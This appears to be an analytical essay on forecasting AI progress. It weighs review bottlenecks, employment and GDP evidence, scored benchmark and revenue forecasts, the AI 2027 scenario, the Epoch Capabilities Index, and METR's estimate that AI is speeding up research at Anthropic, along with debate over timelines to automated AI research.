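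Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied AI's effect on the software that reaches users, as well as on coding. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. If the 180% and 30% figures applied to the same developers, each release would have more than twice as much coding activity behind it as before.

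Human review is one reason why more code doesn't lead to proportionally more software. Suppose a change used to take three hours to write and one hour to review, so a programmer who did both could finish ten in a 40-hour week. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, each change takes an hour and a half, and the programmer finishes about 27. If AI writes instantly, the programmer reviews all week and finishes 40, which is four times the old output and the most that faster writing can achieve.

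If reviewing took a share *r* of the time and AI makes everything else *s* times as fast, output rises by a factor of 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*).

| Share of time spent reviewing before AI | Other work 2x as fast | 5x as fast | 20x as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8x | 3.6x | 6.9x | 10x |
| 25% | 1.6x | 2.5x | 3.5x | 4x |
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.7x | 1.9x | 2x |

The cap falls if AI's changes are longer or harder to read. In the example, 90-minute reviews would limit the gain to 2.7x.

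Anthropic's staff have run into this limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if the agents had produced twice as much.

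*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic occur because an agent is waiting for a person. Employees have started building tools to monitor their agents, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

A forecaster who extrapolates output could therefore miss a coming jump. In the row where reviewing took a quarter of the time, speeding AI up from 5x to 20x raises output by only 40%. If AI then becomes good enough for companies to drop human review, the cap disappears, and output can rise several-fold within months. Past output would not show this coming, but tests of how well AI reviews code might.

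### Missing jobs

Of these records, employment statistics are the least direct evidence about AI. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US calculated in November that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicts. Their report attributes the shortfall to people companies never hired, and names AI as a possible cause. According to Axios, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

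The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the figure of 1.5 million also depends on the trend the analysts chose to extend. Suppose a country had 50 million office jobs at the start of 2020. By mid-2026 it would have 53.3 million if they had grown by 1% a year, but 51.6 million if they had grown by 0.5%. Both growth rates are reasonable, and the choice between them changes the estimate of missing jobs by 1.7 million.

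Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Fortune reported in December. This is about 5,000 a month, and less than a seventh of Burning Glass's total. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since it sounds better than weak sales, or they may avoid mentioning AI. The count also leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill. AI has created work too, and Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above trend.

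Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) supports the idea that AI's effect on employment comes through hiring. People at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they have probably adopted AI more extensively than most.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, tested the connection to AI more directly, by comparing occupations. They divided O*NET's 19,281 tasks into about 99,000 smaller pieces and had language models from three companies rate each piece for successive generations of AI. Each task's exposure to AI is

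E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3,

where A is the percentage of time AI could save, B the percentage of the task AI could complete alone, and C the percentage where people keep an advantage, for example because the work needs physical presence or legal authority. A task with A = 60, B = 40 and C = 30 scores 57.

They then compared these scores with the monthly US labour force survey. Between early 2023 and mid-2026, occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose employment overall. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12 points of extra exposure, which is roughly the difference between an average office occupation and an average computing one. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had held such jobs, so companies apparently hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing them. Workers under 30 make up about a quarter of these occupations, so an 8% fall among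 them lowers total employment by about 2%, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

The declines came mostly from customer service and clerical work, and from young people without a degree. Technical occupations contributed little, although AI's abilities had advanced most there. A forecaster who ranked occupations by job losses would therefore have been wrong about where AI was improving fastest.

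Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. Interest rates rose sharply over the same period, and the technology sector began to shrink in late 2022, just as ChatGPT came out. Some economists blame remote work or think the decline began earlier, and Nordic records show little effect on young workers. But the same comparison for 2017 to 2022 shows no such pattern, and allowing for remote work reduces the estimate by at most half. The decline has also grown, from 3–5% in three-year periods ending in 2025 to about 8% in those ending in 2026. AI is therefore a plausible cause of part of the decline, but the size of that part is unknown.

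### Why GDP may miss AI's output

Growth statistics show even less sign of AI than employment statistics do. This is partly because adoption is slow, but in the Bank of Canada staff paper *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) argue that national accounts also make AI hard to see. Statisticians divide AI among cloud computing, software, professional services and dozens of other categories, and treat most of it as an input to other products.

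Suppose a law firm pays $1 million a year for AI and sells $10 million of advice. GDP counts the $10 million but doesn't add the AI fee, because the price of the advice already includes it. If the AI becomes far better while the fee and the firm's sales stay the same, GDP doesn't change.

Statisticians could in principle adjust for better quality, as they do for computers. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on computing for AI rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, and that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by 94% a year. If spending grows 2.4-fold while each dollar buys about 16 times as much, real output from running AI models grows about 39-fold in a year. Statistical agencies rarely assume that prices fall more than 20–30% a year, even for computer chips. If they assumed a 25% fall for AI, the same rise in spending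 would mean real output grew only 3.2-fold.

The 39-fold figure is hard to interpret as an economic gain because it measures quality by benchmark scores, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that nobody knows how closely those match economic value. If a company pays a sixteenth of last year's price for equally good AI but still uses it to write the same three letters a day, its customers gain almost nothing. The estimate also assumes that companies split their computing power equally between running models and developing them, because data on the actual split are very scarce. The paper does establish that weak GDP growth is not evidence that AI has stopped improving.

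### Which records a forecaster can extend

Employment and GDP figures can confirm that AI has changed the economy, but only after employers have bought it, reorganised around it and changed their hiring. They are hard to extrapolate from because many other things affect them. Even the growing decline in employment among young workers doesn't show when human-level AI will arrive, since a company can stop hiring junior staff long before AI could replace senior ones.

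Records of AI use respond quickly but are too unstable to extrapolate. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. If that monthly growth lasted a year, each researcher would be using over $780,000 worth a day. OpenAI says part of the increase came from switching to more expensive models.

Spending on computing for AI has grown much more steadily, by 145% in 2024 and 142% in 2025. But this spending is an input, so a forecaster still has to work out what AI will be able to do with the computing it buys.

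Agents' success rates on real tasks, sorted by task length, are the closest match to the job data Christiano wanted. So far they cover research work at a few AI companies for less than a year. If OpenAI's 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, doubles every five months from 2.2 hours, it will reach a working week in mid-2028. Extending the trend in the 80% horizon gives early 2038. Several more reports that used the same method and included success rates for short tasks could show which trend is more accurate.

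## How forecasts built on these methods have fared

Records of agents at work are too new for anyone to have scored a forecast based on them. People have been forecasting benchmark scores and revenue for longer. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of such forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

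Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of four groups and his own. The general public underestimated AI most, along with superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

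Todd made most of his own numerical forecasts after he joined a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI got there in April 2026 |
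| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | Todd: $225 billion by the end of 2026 | About $131 billion in October 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic |

Todd expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most people did, but AI passed the score he had forecast for the end of 2026 a year early. He had not expected a score in the nineties until 2030.

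Todd published his scores more than two months before many of the deadlines, which makes forecasters look more prone to underestimating progress than they were. Forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong before the deadline, while those that are too high can't. His own revenue forecast, for example, will probably turn out too high, because the two companies' revenue would have to grow by about 70% in the last weeks of the year to reach it. But early scoring can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath.

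Other forecasters had done well over a shorter period. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast was too low for simple computer tasks, at 60% against an actual 72.6%, and 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test. The forecasters expected 88% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, but AI reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

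Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

### Wrong trends and wrong guesses

Todd forecast progress that was too slow, which he attributes to how he extended trends. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found a speed-up on three of four measures. On those three, separate straight lines for the periods before and after the speed-up best predicted unseen data. A forecaster who fits a single line through both periods will predict progress that is too slow, even if the recent trend holds.

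Todd's other mistake was misjudging the size of improvements in percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on how the trend is extended and where it starts. The top score rose from 2% to about 40% in the year to the end of 2025. Adding the same number of points again would give 78% at the end of 2026. Multiplying the odds of success by the same factor again would give about 90% in September and 96% in December, close to what happened. However, OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% by about the start of 2025, and extending the growth in the odds from there gives only 60% for the end of 2026.

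Revenue forecasts went wrong because growth sped up. At the start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $6.5 billion. Two more years at 2024's growth rate, 3.2x by Todd's figures, would have brought it to about $67 billion, which is less than the superforecasters had expected. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributes the faster growth to OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold.

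The combined growth of Anthropic and OpenAI speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total rises, even if neither company's own growth does. Anthropic started 2026 at $9 billion and OpenAI at about $21 billion. If they had grown by factors of 10 and 3.5, their total would have reached $164 billion by the end of the year. That is 5.5x growth, up from 4.7x in 2025, and only because Anthropic's share was larger. A forecaster would have noticed this by extrapolating the two companies separately.

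Forecasts based on judgement were much further off where there was no trend to extend. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI had done it by November 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected having new ideas to be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers, and no score had measured that gap.

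A forecaster at Redwood Research made a similar mistake about programming. He had expected AI's time horizon on tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that it is about 20 times as long and thinks well over 100 times is plausible. Like Todd, he knew the trend for one kind of task and had to guess how it would apply to another.

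The two kinds of error are hard to separate completely, because Todd used judgement to choose between the old and new trends. But both trends were measured rates, which limited how wrong he could be, while the researchers who answered 2054 had no such limit.

### How fast reality has followed *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over coding and then the rest of AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It contains enough dates and figures to check, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did so in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each measure a pace, where 1 means it is on schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as in the scenario.

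The overall pace was about 65%. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project raised its estimate to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August.

Different measures gave very different results:

- OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 the largest AI company was earning around $65 billion a year, against $38 billion in the scenario.
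- Valuations of $500 billion came in October 2025 instead of June. Counting from publication, that took six months instead of two, a third of the predicted pace.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the project's central forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.
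- Uplift in AI research was far behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

A critic on the blog Second Thoughts noted that uplift was at only 17% of its predicted value. He thought the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. A member of the *AI 2027* team replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast, and that this was evidence of real usefulness. That answers part of the objection, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and uplift is the measure closest to that.

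Some of the scenario's predictions had no numbers. Its early 2026 chapter is about coding automation, and coding agents did become widely used then. It also predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would be merging the country's AI projects and putting enormous effort into acquiring computing power, which did not happen.

Kokotajlo has used the grades to forecast when the Automated Coder, an AI that its developer would rather keep than its human programmers, will arrive. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it arrives in mid-2027, and at 60%, it arrives in early 2028. The people grading the scenario also wrote it, and their choice of how to average the grades moves the date by more than half a year.

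In December 2025 the group replaced its model with one that predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), much of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, METR's evidence contradicted that change.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

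The new model measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to track long trends. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score near zero on FrontierMath, and the best recent models would all score near 100% on an easy test.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link the benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

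score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 12%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

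The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with chess ratings, and no value on it corresponds to human level. Epoch AI rescales the numbers for the published index. On the original scale, GPT-4 was at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models were improving by 0.55 a year.

Ho and colleagues also found that capability (C) predicts METR's time horizon fairly well. The horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), which gives about three hours for GPT-5. Another year of progress at the same rate would bring C to 3.2 and the horizon to 23 hours in October 2026. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, less than twice that. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but this simple extrapolation did better than most of the forecasters Todd scored.

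A single score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. If a company works mainly on skills that many benchmarks cover, its models' scores will rise faster than their ability to do other things.

### Three methods and one forecaster

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used the ECI in a model that forecasts the Automated Coder in three ways.

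The uplift method extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives programmers. With Kokotajlo's figures (2x now, 20x at the end point and a doubling time of five months), it gives a date of May 2028. He had little firm data for these figures. His 2x lies between METR's disputed experimental result of 1.04x and the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported. Staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which he lengthened to five partly because two colleagues had a "subjective sense" that progress was slower.

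The revenue method fits a curve that relates the leading AI company's revenue run rate to the ECI. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, which then took a year. Relating revenue to the ECI is better than extending revenue over time, because the forecast changes if a shortage of computing power slows AI down or automated research speeds it up. But the forecasters still have to guess how much the leading company will earn when the Automated Coder arrives. They also expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

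The table starts from Anthropic's $65 billion in August and shows how much these guesses matter.

| Revenue when the Automated Coder arrives | Revenue grows 10x a year | Revenue grows 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | October 2027 | February 2028 |
| $3 trillion | April 2028 | October 2028 |
| $10 trillion | October 2028 | June 2029 |

The time-horizon method extends METR's trend until AI can do sufficiently long tasks, and again somebody has to guess how long is sufficient.

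*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that all three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo said the methods had agreed "independently", because he guessed the inputs first and calculated the dates afterwards. The group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he chose his uplift figures.

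The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks. Each method has an end point that nobody has measured, and someone who already expects AI to automate coding around 2028 will tend to find end points plausible if they lead to that date. In the table, reasonable guesses give dates twenty months apart. All three methods also use the same model of how computing power and research produce better AI, so a mistake in that model would affect every date.

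Averaging methods also doesn't remove the errors they share. If three methods are each typically wrong by 12 months and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by about 7 months. If 10 of those months come from a mistake they all share, the average is still wrong by almost 11 months.

The dates depended more on the forecaster than on the method. These are their forecasts for the Automated Coder after each had adjusted the model's results:

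| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters' medians are more than two years apart, although they all used the same three methods. Part of the gap arises because Lifland and Halstead allowed more time for problems that the model leaves out. Better evidence of agreement would come from several people who each used only one method and did not know the others' results.

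### What METR found at Anthropic

The next big change in the group's forecasts came from evidence the August model had not used. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

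METR mainly used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because other companies tune their models more to benchmarks.

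This evidence was mostly a trend in test scores, which METR interpreted with the help of interviews and company records, rather than revenue or an impression from chatting with a model. Outsiders can examine the trend but not much of the reasoning about its cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

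The AI Futures Project estimated from METR's result that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speed-up put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they had judged reality to be behind it.

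On 10 November they published new dates for a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, their name for the full automation of AI research. Kokotajlo had previously put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. Now all of them thought it would likely happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was their biggest single reason, but they also tried several new calculations:

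| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

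For the last of these, the group ran its model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs would reach that speed-up. The runs that were kept have unusual settings, and a model that fits current events only with such settings may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues think the model was wrong but could not establish how. When they also required a modest speed-up of 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later.

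### Why revenue gave no clear warning

None of the new calculations uses revenue, which had given little sign of what METR found. Revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI sped up early in 2026, but forecasters could explain that by Anthropic's growing market share and the popularity of coding agents. While METR's staff were at Anthropic, the company's revenue run rate rose from about $65 billion to $81 billion, a pace that would roughly triple it in a year but was far slower than earlier in 2026.

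Anthropic's revenue grew much more slowly than its past link to capability implied. At the old pace of progress, revenue grew about tenfold a year, so progress at 1.9 times that pace should have raised growth to about 80-fold a year (10^1.9). From January to October, revenue grew ninefold, or about 16-fold a year. Part of the gap probably arises because Anthropic uses models itself before selling them, and a company can't serve 80 times as many customers without far more computing power.

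The speed-up may already have begun when the project published its August forecast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders could not have learned this from Anthropic's sales or from chatting with the models it had released.

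### Doubts about the new dates

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions whether METR's evidence justifies such a large revision. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with them. He notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the speed-up, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the growth of experimental computing power makes AI progress 1.24 times as fast, which would be about a quarter of the speed-up METR measured. A company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to give them more computing power, so Tadepalli expects that both higher productivity and more computing power for experiments contributed.

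He also doubts that AI helps Anthropic's staff as much as they say. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they reported working 12 times as fast in October. Cotra had reached a similar figure by estimating how much labour must speed up to double overall progress. Because better methods are only one source of progress, she reasoned that doubling it requires discovering them two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally to those discoveries, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She guessed about ten times, since new ideas also get harder to find.

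Tadepalli calculates that even a more modest 7x would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, which he finds unbelievable. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates that this corresponds to an uplift of only 1.3x. The two companies' staff may differ, and they were asked different questions, so the comparison casts doubt on the 12x but doesn't establish the true figure.

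Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but an AI that is superhuman at that might still lack the data to master other work. The report can't show how long it would take to get from one to the other.

Ege Erdil doubts that automated research will keep speeding itself up for long. In his November debate with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel, he said they disagreed mainly about a *software-only singularity*. This is a feedback loop in which AI finds ever better ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Without such a loop, AI needs more chips and data to keep improving quickly. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

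METR's estimate does not settle this, because Anthropic's computing power was growing while its progress sped up. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who has modelled such feedback loops for years, considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power.

Erdil and Kokotajlo have both shortened their timelines. Erdil once expected AI that could do any remote job to take 40 years, then 30, and his date for full automation is now 14 years away. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved two years earlier between the start of 2026 and August. These revisions don't show whose current forecast is right.

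The next two years will only partly test Kokotajlo's and Erdil's views. Kokotajlo gives at least a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. If it happens, someone who had trusted both equally should favour Kokotajlo's view by at least 2.5 to 1 (50% against 20%). If it doesn't, and Kokotajlo's figure was exactly 50%, they should favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1 (80% against 50%).
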